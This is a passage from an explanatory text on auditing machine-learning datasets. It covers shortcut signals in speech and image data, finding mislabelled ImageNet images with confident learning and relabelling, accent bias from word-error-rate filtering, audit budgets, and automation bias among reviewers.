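Comparing a model's accuracy with chance can miss an association when most reviews are positive. In the invented kettle reviews used earlier to explain word counts, 80% were positive overall, but only 60% of those that named Kestrel were. A model that saw only the brand would do best by answering "positive" every time, so its accuracy would be 80%, the same as the chance level. If the auditor used equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the brand would raise accuracy only from 50% to 50.3%, because just one review in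 200 names Kestrel. Word counts are better for finding such rare signals. Hiding part of the review is more useful for signals that are present in most reviews but not tied to one word, such as length or punctuation.

### Detecting fake voices from silence

An auditor can test a speech dataset by removing the speech and keeping the silence. Researchers have studied this most closely in ASVspoof 2019, a dataset for training detectors to distinguish real voices from synthetic ones. They usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of real recordings it rejects. Random guessing gives 50%.

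In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network using only the length of the silence before speech began in each recording. The network's equal error rate was 15.1%. Text-to-speech programs usually produce little or no silence at the start and end, while recordings of real people often have a pause at both.

In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) blanked out the speech but kept the silence in place. One detector still had an equal error rate of 6.24%, compared with 1.14% for complete recordings. The share of silence in a recording was enough to detect most speech generated from text, with error rates between 0.2% and 8%. It was little better than guessing for fakes made by converting one person's recording into another person's voice, because these keep the original's pauses. The detector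 did better on these fakes, with error rates of 6 to 20%, probably because the conversion changes the breathing and background noise in the pauses.

Müller and colleagues accept that a detector may reasonably use how the silence in a recording sounds, since a synthetic voice may not imitate breathing or microphone noise perfectly. They consider it bias when a detector relies on the difference in the silence's length, which anyone making a fake could remove by adding a pause.

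### Diagnosing illness without the voice

Liu and colleagues studied the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. They joined the silent parts of each recording and trained a model to predict the diagnosis from them. It was 98.9% accurate, compared with 97.2% for the complete recordings. They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices. It still predicted the participants' diagnoses with 83.1% accuracy.

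The researchers suspected background noise and other features of the recording environment. After they reduced the noise and equalised the volume, accuracy on silence alone fell to 63.1%. This seems to be chance level. The study had 168 participants with the disease and 99 without, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would have been right about 63% of the time if the silent recordings had the same mix. Accuracy on complete recordings fell to 82%, which is probably closer to what the model can learn from speech.

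Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other clinical datasets. These are their F1 scores for one type of model, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size:

| Dataset | What the model predicted | Speakers | Full recording | Non-speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
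| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that models may often rely on something other than the disorder. The evidence is weaker than for the Pitt corpus, because they tested each model on only about a fifth of the speakers, which is three people for TORGO and seven for MDVR-KCL. With a different set of features, removing the noise *raised* the MDVR-KCL score for non-speech from 0.52 to 0.87, probably because such small tests are unreliable.

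Similar scores can also mean that neither version worked. About 76% of the people in DAIC-WoZ were not depressed, so a model that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. With the same alternative features, the scores were 0.66 for full recordings and 0.67 for non-speech.

Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma could only test whether a model recognised the recording site, which it did from non-speech alone. In a dataset that also included healthy speakers, the site would bias a diagnosis only if the proportion of patients differed between sites. An auditor could check this by counting the patients and healthy speakers at each site.

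### From a usable signal to a model that relies on it

When a model succeeds without the relevant part, the rest must contain a usable signal, but the test doesn't identify it. In the Pitt corpus, the signal could have been hiss, volume or the hum of a machine, and the researchers narrowed it down only by removing noise and volume differences together. The test also doesn't show that a model trained on complete items relies on the signal. When Xiao and colleagues gave only backgrounds to networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the networks recognised 12 to 21% of them, far fewer than models trained on backgrounds alone did.

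Testing whether a model relies on a hidden signal requires an intervention, such as removing the signal from the test data. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of a speech model, using complete ASVspoof recordings. They then trimmed the silence from the start and end of the test recordings only. The equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer, so all the classifiers had relied on silence to some extent.

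Such a change can also confuse a model just by making the input unfamiliar. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this when they pasted objects onto new backgrounds. ResNet-50, a standard network, was 96.2% accurate on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. The cutting and pasting therefore accounted for most of the loss, and only the last 6 points measured reliance on the kind of background. Across five networks trained on ImageNet, this last part of the loss ranged from 6 to 14 points.

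Retraining can show whether the data caused a model's reliance on a hidden signal. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on pictures with random backgrounds, its accuracy on backgrounds alone was only about 15%. On objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a normally trained model, but it was less accurate on the original pictures, where the background was a useful clue.

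### Editing faces

Interventions are easy in text, where an auditor can replace "Kestrel" with another brand and leave every other word alone. Nobody can photograph the same person with a different skin tone, so Balakrishnan and colleagues created series of matching faces with a generative model, which produces each face from a list of numbers. People rated generated faces for attributes such as gender, skin tone and hair length, and the researchers used the ratings to work out how to change the numbers so that one attribute changed and the others stayed roughly constant. They then ran gender classifiers on the faces and compared the results with people's judgements.

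In an observational comparison of photographs of real people, error rates varied with gender and skin tone, but in the experiment they varied with gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Confounding could explain the difference. If dark-skinned women in the photographs more often had short hair, a classifier that mistook short-haired women for men would appear to be biased by skin tone. It would still make more mistakes for dark-skinned women in those photographs, so the observational result still matters to anyone affected by the errors.

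Unintended changes, the weakness that Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged, can create a false effect. Suppose that darkening the skin also shortens the hair in a fifth of the edited portraits of women, and that short hair raises a classifier's error rate by 10 percentage points. The experiment would then show a 2-point effect of skin tone even if skin tone had no effect. Generators are prone to such mistakes because they learn which attributes occur together in their training data. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of the three web collections, and a classifier identified which collection was behind a generated picture with 77.6% accuracy.

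Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the edits to overlap less and by having people rate the finished faces instead of assuming that each edit had worked. An auditor can also compare each edited face with its original and discard pairs in which something else has changed. However, people can only reject changes they can see, and a classifier may respond to traces as faint as those left by resizing.

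## Finding wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is slow, so auditors often start with the items where a trained model disagrees with the recorded label. People then decide which of those labels are wrong.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described a method that builds this list in four steps:

1. Predict the label of every item with a model trained on other items. The usual way is to split the dataset into, say, five parts, train on four, predict the labels of the fifth, and repeat until every part has had its turn. A model that had trained on an item could simply have memorised its wrong label.
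2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class among the items labelled with it.
3. Find each item's likely class, which is the one whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the item out of the count.
4. Count the items for each combination of given and likely label.

Here is an invented example with six product reviews:

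| Review | Given label | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.95 | 0.05 | Positive |
| 2 | Positive | 0.90 | 0.10 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | 0.40 | 0.60 | **Negative** |
| 4 | Negative | 0.30 | 0.70 | Negative |
| 5 | Negative | 0.55 | 0.45 | Negative |
| 6 | Negative | 0.95 | 0.05 | **Positive** |

The threshold for "positive" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.40)/3 = 0.75, and the threshold for "negative" is (0.70 + 0.45 + 0.05)/3 = 0.40. The counts are:

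| | Likely positive | Likely negative |
|---|---|---|
| Given positive | 2 | 1 |
| Given negative | 1 | 2 |

Reviews 3 and 6 may be mislabelled. Review 5 is not flagged because the model leans towards "positive", and the 0.55 probability it gives that label here is low compared with the 0.75 it typically gives to reviews labelled "positive". A simpler rule that always took the more probable label would flag review 5 too.

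In a real dataset, some items reach no threshold, so the method scales each row to match the number of items with that given label. Each cell off the diagonal then gives the estimated number of items of one class that carry another class's label, which helps an auditor distinguish bias from random mistakes. In ImageNet, for example, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carry the label "projectile".

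The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. Under this assumption, a leopard can be more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but every picture of a leopard has the same chance of each error. Many of the errors that matter in a bias audit violate this assumption. For instance, when reviewers give a product one star because the parcel was late, the error depends on the delivery.

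A model can also learn a consistent error. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all of ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" images show domestic ferrets. A model trained on these images will give the wrong label a high probability, so confident learning won't flag them.

A more accurate model may be worse at finding wrong labels. In a 2021 audit of ten datasets, Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 models on ImageNet pictures whose labels people had corrected. NASNet ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This comparison favours ResNet-18 because the audit used a similar model, ResNet-50, to propose the corrections.

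Kisel and colleagues' results support the same conclusion without this problem. They compared models on 1,894 pictures that trained annotators had given a single new label contradicting the official one. EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, was the most accurate on the official labels overall, but it predicted the new label for only 27% of these pictures. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, predicted it for 38%. An auditor looking for systematic errors should therefore include a model that did not learn from the labels under review.

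### Flagged and unflagged images

In the 2021 audit, confident learning flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged image to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three chose it as the only correct answer. This review covered only 11% of the set and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 54% of the flagged images.

The saving was larger for Amazon Reviews. The method flagged 533,249 of about 10 million reviews, and workers checked a random 1,000 of these. They confirmed 732, which implies about 390,000 wrong labels, or 3.9% of the reviews. However, the workers reached no majority answer on 430 of the 732, so many of these reviews may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

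To find out what the method had missed, experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet class:

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's alternative is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither label is right | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Both labels are right | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| All counted as errors | 41.4% | 16.0% |

A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely as an unflagged one to have an error. The ratio is about four if "both" doesn't count as an error, so the method is better at finding labels that are simply wrong.

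Most of the errors were among the unflagged images, because these made up 89% of the total. Counting these errors raised Northcutt and colleagues' estimate from 6% of the validation set to nearly 20%. Confident learning had therefore found at most about a third of the errors. It is useful when only a few labels can be checked, but the number of confirmed errors is only a lower limit on the number in the dataset.

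### Different error rates for the same images

Other researchers have since published different figures for these 50,000 images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two complete relabellings, ReaL from 2020 and ReImageNet from 2026.

| Estimate | How people checked the labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 audit | Crowd workers judged only the flagged images | 5.8% |
| 2021 audit, adjusted | Experts also judged a sample of unflagged images | about 20% |
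| ReaL | Raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed | 15.7% |
| ReImageNet | Trained annotators drew boxes around the objects they noticed | 11.1% |

The 5.8% figure is low because nobody had checked the other images. The 20% figure is high mainly because it includes pictures that show the object named by the official label along with something else. Guo treats such pictures as correctly labelled. Leaving them out of the experts' results gives about 9%, fairly close to ReImageNet's 11.1%.

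The ReImageNet figure depends on how wrong labels are counted. Volkov and colleagues put it at about 12%. Guo excluded the 2% of images on which annotators were unsure and accepted equivalent names for the same class, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop".

ReaL finds errors in 11.1% of the official labels, and ReImageNet in 15.7%. They agree on whether the official label is right for 86% of images, but they would agree on 77% by chance because both accept most labels, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4. These figures imply that both reject the official label for about 6.4% of images and that only one rejects it for another 14%.

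An auditor who reports an error rate has to say whether a second valid label counts as an error and who decided the doubtful cases.

### Images that every model gets wrong

Guo also tested whether an auditor could find wrong labels by collecting the images that models fail to recognise. All 66 classifiers in the main experiment got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Under ReaL, the share was 69%.

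Requiring more models to fail makes the list shorter and richer in errors, but it also misses more of them. The last column here is calculated from Guo's other figures:

| Images to check | Number of images | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 50,000 | 11% | 100% |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | about 12,500 | 28% | about 63% |
| Four chosen models are all wrong | about 5,400 | 41% | about 40% |
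| All 66 models are wrong | 1,892 | 61% | about 21% |

A simple ranking works almost as well as the strictest rule. Guo sorted the images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the official label, then took as many images from the bottom as the strictest rule had selected. Of these, 58% were mislabelled, and the two lists shared 77% of their images. The ranking is more convenient for an auditor, who can start at the bottom and stop when the budget runs out.

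Nobody should delete these images without looking at them, because 39% of the images that all 66 models got wrong had a correct label. Most of the correctly labelled images showed several labelled objects. Only 11% of the total were what people usually mean by "hard" images, with one correctly labelled object that no model named.

Northcutt and colleagues report that confident learning flagged some correctly labelled pictures, including an airplane seen from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. If auditors deleted all such pictures, typical views would make up a larger share of the dataset, and the search for label errors would have created representation bias.

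Some researchers have made the opposite mistake of assuming that every image a model misclassifies is hard. ImageNet-Hard, a test set for image classifiers, contains pictures that one model could not recognise in any of 324 zoomed crops. Guo found that for 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet, none of the labels the test accepts is correct.

ImageNet-A, another test set built from models' failures, doesn't seem to have a higher share of wrong labels than ImageNet itself. One person checked 200 of its pictures for Guo without seeing any model's answers, and 10% of the 140 clear cases had a wrong label. Its creators asked people to select clear pictures of single objects from those the models got wrong, which probably removed many of the errors. They also let the models choose among only 200 classes, which Guo's tests show lowers the share of wrong labels among the failures.

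### GPT-4o against trained annotators

So far, people have made the final decision on which labels are wrong, but trained annotators also make mistakes. While developing ReImageNet, Kisel and colleagues measured how often this happens. By then, their annotators had relabelled 31,250 images and contradicted the official label on 2,972. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' new labels on about half of these 2,972.

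Annotators then looked at each image again, along with the answers from GPT-4o and another model, the official label and their group's own earlier label, in random order and without knowing which was which. They accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with the earlier label, in 52.6% of the disputed cases where the group had recorded one label and 49.5% of those where it had recorded several.

A label was completely wrong 50.6% of the time when it was the only one the group had recorded, but when the group had recorded several, all of them were wrong only 8.7% of the time. When the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in cases with several labels, they usually added it to labels they kept.

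Kisel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a useful assistant for finding errors, which seems right. But the disputed cases made up only about 5% of the relabelled images and were among the most difficult, so the result doesn't show that the model labels images as well as trained people do. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that the model and the annotators shared.

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Guo tested two much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only when both rejected it. These are the results, with ReImageNet as the reference:

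| Images | Rejected labels that were wrong | Wrong labels that the models found |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because classifiers failed | 86% | 68% |
| Random | 68% | 47% |

On the random images, only 36% of the labels that ReaL's human raters rejected were wrong according to ReImageNet, although they found slightly more of the errors (56%) than the two models did. The models therefore matched ReImageNet about as well as these earlier raters did. But this sample contained only about 32 wrong labels, and the models' performance varied a lot between datasets. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the 14 errors that the human annotator identified.

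How an auditor groups the images also affects the results. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten pictures at a time, all from the same official class, it often gave all ten the same label. Its agreement with the official labels rose from 76% to 86%, but its agreement with the annotators' labels rose only from 81% to 85%. Someone who checks a dataset folder by folder could therefore miss many errors. Mixing the classes at random avoids this problem.

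### Comparing transcripts with a recogniser's output

In speech datasets, the label is usually a transcript. The standard check runs a speech recogniser on each clip and compares its output with the transcript. The measure is the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the transcript.

If the transcript has ten words and the recogniser replaces two of them and omits one, the word error rate is 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. NVIDIA's *WER Filtering*, a guide to the company's data-preparation software, calls this check "the primary quality control mechanism" and gives an example that discards every clip above 30%.

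Filtering can help when many transcripts are bad. In *That doesn't sound right*, Le Ferrand, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied recordings by field linguists, who often transcribe languages they don't speak fluently. Filtering the data with an automatic measure of transcript quality lowered the error rate of speech recognisers trained on it, both for real collections and for ones the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

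A filter can also remove only a small share of the data. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) trained a recogniser for each language on half of the samples from every recording and tested it on the other half. It then removed samples where more than 10% of the characters in the recogniser's output were wrong when compared with the transcript, about 1.7% of the total. Each recogniser was tested on voices that were also in its training data, so unfamiliar accents were probably less of a problem than they would be for a general-purpose recogniser.

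### What the filter does to accents

A high word error rate can mean that the transcript is wrong or that the recogniser handles the speaker's accent badly. The clearest evidence of how much this could matter comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, in which Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the excerpt, and all transcribed by experts.

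The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues did not test a filter, but removing every excerpt with an error rate above 50% would discard 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts and only 1.6% of the white speakers', although experts had transcribed them. Black speakers' share of the excerpts would fall from 50% to 44%. NVIDIA's stricter example cut-off of 30% would discard even more excerpts.

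The filter would also change which Black speakers remained. Error rates were higher for people who used more features of African American Vernacular English. The median error rate was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most, and 20% in Rochester, New York, where they used the fewest. The filter would therefore remove more data from the speakers whose dialect is most needed for training a recogniser.

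The two groups came from separate collections recorded in different places, so recording differences may explain part of the gap. But accent seems to be the main cause, because the gap was just as large when the researchers compared identical phrases.

Counting the flagged clips would also mislead an auditor. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clips from each group, and 2% of each group's transcripts are wrong. If the filter flags all the wrong transcripts, and also flags correct ones at the rates above, it will flag 36 clips from white speakers and 245 from Black speakers. The transcripts of Black speakers would seem nearly seven times as likely to be wrong, although the true rates are equal.

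Speech recognisers have improved since 2020, but *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) found that differences in pronunciation, especially of vowels, were still associated with unequal error rates, most strongly for African American speakers.

Filters used in practice can also change the mix of a collection considerably. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) filtered data for speech synthesis by combining the word error rate with measures of sound quality and the share of speech in each clip. The filter kept 97.7% of LibriTTS-R, a collection of studio-quality readings, but only 48.2% of the noisier part of People's Speech. Clean recordings are useful for synthesis, but training a recogniser on the filtered data would mean training on far less everyday speech. The figures don't show how much of the loss was due to accent.

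Spelling differences, such as those between the two written forms of Norwegian, can have the same effect as an accent. In one example sentence from Lau and colleagues, spelling differences alone produce a word error rate of 50%, so a filter would discard a correct transcript.

Word boundaries cause similar problems. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, Gatere (2026) trained a Kikuyu recogniser with a word error rate of 43% but a character error rate of only 7.8%, ignoring spaces. A 30% limit on word errors could discard much of this speech, so a limit on character errors is safer for languages with variable spelling or spacing.

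Gatere also argues against removing valid speech just because it is difficult for a model, since this would bias the collection. *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a study of how recognisers' performance differs between standard and minority varieties of English, used a cautious filter. It removed a recording only if every recogniser tested had a word error rate above 100% on it. This should spare most correctly transcribed speech, but it will miss transcripts with only a few wrong words.

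None of these studies counted the accents in a dataset before and after filtering by word error rate. An auditor could make this comparison in Common Voice for the speakers who declared an accent, and listen to some of the flagged clips from each accent group before deleting anything.

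## Planning an audit with people and machines

Lafargue and colleagues write that manual auditing is not cost-effective for large datasets, but they still needed hand-labelled faces to train the skin-type classifier for their automated audit. Most audits will need both people and software. The table compares the main methods and gives their costs for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1k.

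| | Full inspection | Hand-checked sample | Metadata counts | Model labelling | Open-ended discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1,700 hours (crowd) to 23,800 hours (expert) | 19 hours for 1,000 images (expert) | Minutes | Computing time, plus a hand-checked sample | About a day of computing, plus 41 hours of reading |
| Coverage | Every item, usually for one question | A few thousand items | Every item with a recorded answer | Every item | Every item, but only features the model represents |
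| Rare cases | Reviewers may miss 30% or more | Mostly absent below 1 in 1,000 | Found if someone recorded them | Found, but often among many false alarms | Often missed, because rare features are unstable |
| Unlisted biases | Only if a reviewer happens to notice | Only if a reviewer happens to notice | No, except for words in text | No | Yes |
| Typical errors | Fatigue, changing definitions | Chance, plus reviewers' mistakes | Empty or wrong fields | Error rates that differ between groups | Misleading feature names, trivial skews |
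| Repeatability | Low, because results depend on instructions | Good if the auditor keeps the sample and instructions | Exact | Good if the same model stays available | Partial, because each run finds somewhat different features |
| Privacy | Reviewers see everything | Reviewers see little | Nobody sees the items | Creates new personal data about everyone | Reviewers see only examples |

An automated audit can intrude on privacy more than a manual one. A model that labels race in every photograph creates a sensitive record about everyone in the dataset, whereas a manual check of 1,000 photographs shows the reviewer only those pictures.

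Whether an auditor can reproduce a model's labels depends on who controls the model. Volkov and colleagues point out that outputs from closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are not repeatable and the models may stop being available. An auditor should therefore save the labels as well as the instructions that produced them.

### The order of work

Suppose a British bank wants to use the English part of Common Voice to train a speech recogniser for telephone calls. An audit could proceed as follows:

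1. State the intended use and the groups that matter. The bank has many older customers and many with Scottish or Welsh accents. Its customer records show what age distribution the speech should match.
2. Count what the metadata record. In release 25, speakers who gave their age as 60 or over recorded 5.2% of the clips. Another 35.7% have no declared age, so the true share could be as high as 40.9%. Only 119 people declared a Welsh accent, and they recorded 3,032 clips.
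3. Check a random sample by hand. Listeners estimate the speaker's age group and note anything else that might matter, such as hiss or a voice that sounds synthetic.
4. Label every clip with a model and correct the totals using the hand-checked sample. The models from 2025 discussed earlier were poor at recognising age, so this step is worthwhile only if the sample shows that a newer one does better.
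5. Search for biases that nobody has listed. The auditor could group similar voices and find the groups that a recogniser handles worst, or test whether a model can predict the accent from silence alone.
6. Have people judge what the software flagged. Someone from Wales is more likely to know whether a flagged transcript is wrong or the recogniser simply failed to understand a Welsh speaker.
7. Record what nobody examined. Common Voice consists of sentences read aloud, so this audit can't show how well the data represent unscripted conversation on a poor telephone line.

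People check a sample by hand before the model runs because they often discover problems with a definition only when they apply it, as the ReImageNet annotators did. Changing the definition of "hiss" after listeners have checked 2,000 clips wastes about a day of their work, while changing it after the model has run means labeling 2.6 million clips again. Finishing the hand check first also prevents the model's answers from influencing the listeners.

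Díaz and colleagues recommend noting which results depend on a model's predictions and recording the effort and resources each analysis required, its findings and the action that followed. The possible actions depend on who is responsible for the dataset. Common Voice could recruit more Welsh speakers, while the bank could record its own customers, test the finished recogniser on Welsh speech or choose another dataset. An outside auditor may only be able to publish a warning.

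Removing data can create a new bias. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, filtering sexual content out of LAION-400M could have removed nearly half of the items that contained some terms for sexual minorities. They suggest rebalancing the data afterwards or tagging the sexual content instead of deleting it.

### A budget for ImageNet-1k

For the training images of ImageNet-1k, the human work might look like this:

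| Task | Amount | Time per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sample from every class | 100,000 images | 4.8 seconds (crowd) | 133 |
| Measure the labelling model's errors | 2,000 images | 67 seconds (expert) | 37 |
| Check possible label errors | 5,000 images | 67 seconds (expert) | 93 |
| Read possible biases found by ConceptScope | 2,450 pairs of concept and class | 1 minute (assumed) | 41 |
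| Total | | | 304 |

The mixed audit takes about a sixth of a person-year in total. Expert review of every training image would take about 23,800 hours, or 13 person-years, so the mixed audit needs 1.3% of that time.

That comparison makes the mixed audit look better than it is, because most of its images get only a quick look. Crowd workers could answer one simple question about every training image in about 1,700 hours, less than six times the budget, but this would leave the other questions unanswered.

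The budget is also optimistic, because it allows for only one look at each image and leaves out computing, training the reviewers and rewriting the instructions. Having three crowd workers check the class samples would add 267 hours. Still, even if the audit took twice as long as planned, it would take less than 3% of the time needed for a full expert review.

If confident learning flagged the same share of training images as it did of validation images, it would list about 139,000 possible label errors, so the 5,000 to be checked would be a small part of the list. Checking the most suspicious 5,000 would find the most errors, but checking a random 5,000 would show what share of the listed labels are wrong, to within 1.4 percentage points. The random sample is better for a bias audit because it also shows which classes or groups have the most errors.

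If money is short, checking flagged images is the easiest task to cut. Checking 1,000 instead of 5,000 would save 74 hours and widen the margin of error only to about 3 points. Cutting the 2,000 images used to measure the model's errors would be a worse choice, because every corrected figure depends on them. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 120 members of a group that makes up 6% of the images. To compare groups, the auditor should oversample images that the model assigned to the small group and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

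Experts are most useful for labeling classes that look alike. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which one expert label for such classes was better than the average of ten crowd labels. An auditor could therefore send images of dog breeds and snakes to experts and images of teapots to crowd workers.

### A budget for Common Voice English

For Common Voice, the auditor could choose 2,000 of the 99,724 English speakers at random and listen to one clip from each. The average clip lasts 5.3 seconds. If listening and answering take 15 seconds per clip, the sample takes 8.3 hours, and the margin of error for any share is at most 2.2 percentage points. At the same speed, checking all 2.57 million clips would take about six person-years.

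This sample describes only the speakers. A separate random sample of 2,000 clips would describe the recordings with about the same precision and take another 8.3 hours.

Neither sample is large enough to assess small groups. The 2,000 speakers would include only about five who declared a Scottish accent. Listening to one clip from each of the 267 Scottish speakers would take 1.1 hours, so an auditor who cares about Scottish English should include them all.

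The auditor should also check whether the transcripts that a speech recogniser flags are wrong. Listening to 100 flagged clips for each of the ten largest named accents would take about four hours.

### When reviewers follow the model

People can correct a model's mistakes only if they notice them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how suggestions from a language model affect annotators. In the main experiment, crowd workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

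Workers who saw no suggestions agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. Other workers, who saw those labels as suggestions, agreed with 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Workers also took longer with suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

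The suggestions also changed how often workers applied some labels. Workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts without suggestions and to 19 when GPT-4's labels were listed below the text. An auditor measuring how often people gave this reason would have got a figure nearly five times as high with the suggestions.

GPT-4 also appeared to perform much better when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with ones it had influenced. Its average F1 score was 0.79 on that comparison, up from 0.47 against the labels of unassisted workers. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been better than the workers' own choices, since these labels require interpretation, but an auditor can't measure a model's errors using labels that the model helped to choose.

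People also miss errors in factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted some errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of figures that broke the definitions shown on the screen.

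Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show how much the suggestions worsened people's answers. Misunderstanding the definitions probably explains much of the 31%. In one table that required similar knowledge, 79% of people rejected a correct suggestion, trusting the computer too little. Reviewers in a dataset audit are also more likely to miss errors that depend on a definition, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, than obvious mistakes.

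People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. Requiring people to enter the right value made them reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so their accuracy changed little.

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong advice. In 29 others, an expert corrected a mistake after receiving correct advice. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the share of experts' assessments misled by wrong advice must be higher than 7% among those where the advice was wrong.

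A sudden rise in agreement between reviewers after they start seeing suggested labels is a warning sign of automation bias. To test for it directly, an auditor can show some reviewers a label known to be wrong and show others no label. If 5% of reviewers call a coyote a grey wolf when they see no label, but 40% do so when they see the suggestion "grey wolf", they are relying on the suggestion.

The best safeguard is to hide the model's answer until reviewers have recorded their own. Another approach, described in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), is to show reviewers objects from all classes in mixed order with no suggested label. They have to choose a different answer each time, so they can't get into the habit of clicking "yes". Making suggestions optional and hiding which model they came from may help, but Volkov and colleagues did both and still acknowledge that the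 suggestions may have influenced their annotators.

If reviewers need suggestions to work quickly, the auditor can adjust the results. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) found a significant bias towards the suggested label in several image datasets and proposed a correction, which *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* also uses:

*B* = (*A* − *δ*) / (1\* − *δ*).

Here *A* is the share of reviewers who chose the suggested label, *δ* is the share who would choose it only because it was suggested, and 1\* is the share that counts as complete acceptance. If *A* is 0.7, *δ* is 0.4 and 1\* is 1, the corrected share is 0.5. The auditor could estimate *δ* by including items with known answers.

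Reviewers may also neglect items that the model marks as certain. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) recommends regularly sending some of these for review and tracking how often people correct them. The ImageNet results support this advice, since most label errors in the validation set were in images that confident learning had not flagged.

### When the model shares the bias

Even if reviewers work independently, a labelling model may have the same bias that the auditor is trying to measure. Suppose a photo collection shows 1,000 nurses, 70% of them women, and 1,000 engineers, 30% of them women. The model has learned the usual stereotypes, so it labels a fifth of the male nurses as women and a fifth of the female engineers as men. With these labels, women make up 76% of the nurses and 24% of the engineers, so the audit measures a gap of 52 percentage points instead of the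 true 40.

Checking the labels with a second model may not help. If both models learned from similar web images, they could make the same mistakes, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Schroeder and colleagues' results show how misleading this kind of check could be. Another language model, Llama 3.1, had an F1 score of 0.62 when they treated GPT-4's labels as correct, but only 0.44 when they used labels from unassisted people. The two models may have interpreted the labels similarly to each other but differently from the people.

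Two warning signs are therefore models that agree with each other more than either agrees with people, and errors that go in opposite directions in different groups. In the example, a hand-checked sample of 200 nurses would contain about 12 errors, all men labelled as women, while the errors among engineers would all be women labelled as men.

The main safeguard is a random sample from each group, labelled by people who haven't seen the model's answers. The auditor can use this sample to correct the shares. Any second model should be trained on different data, and the auditor should measure how often both models make the same mistake.

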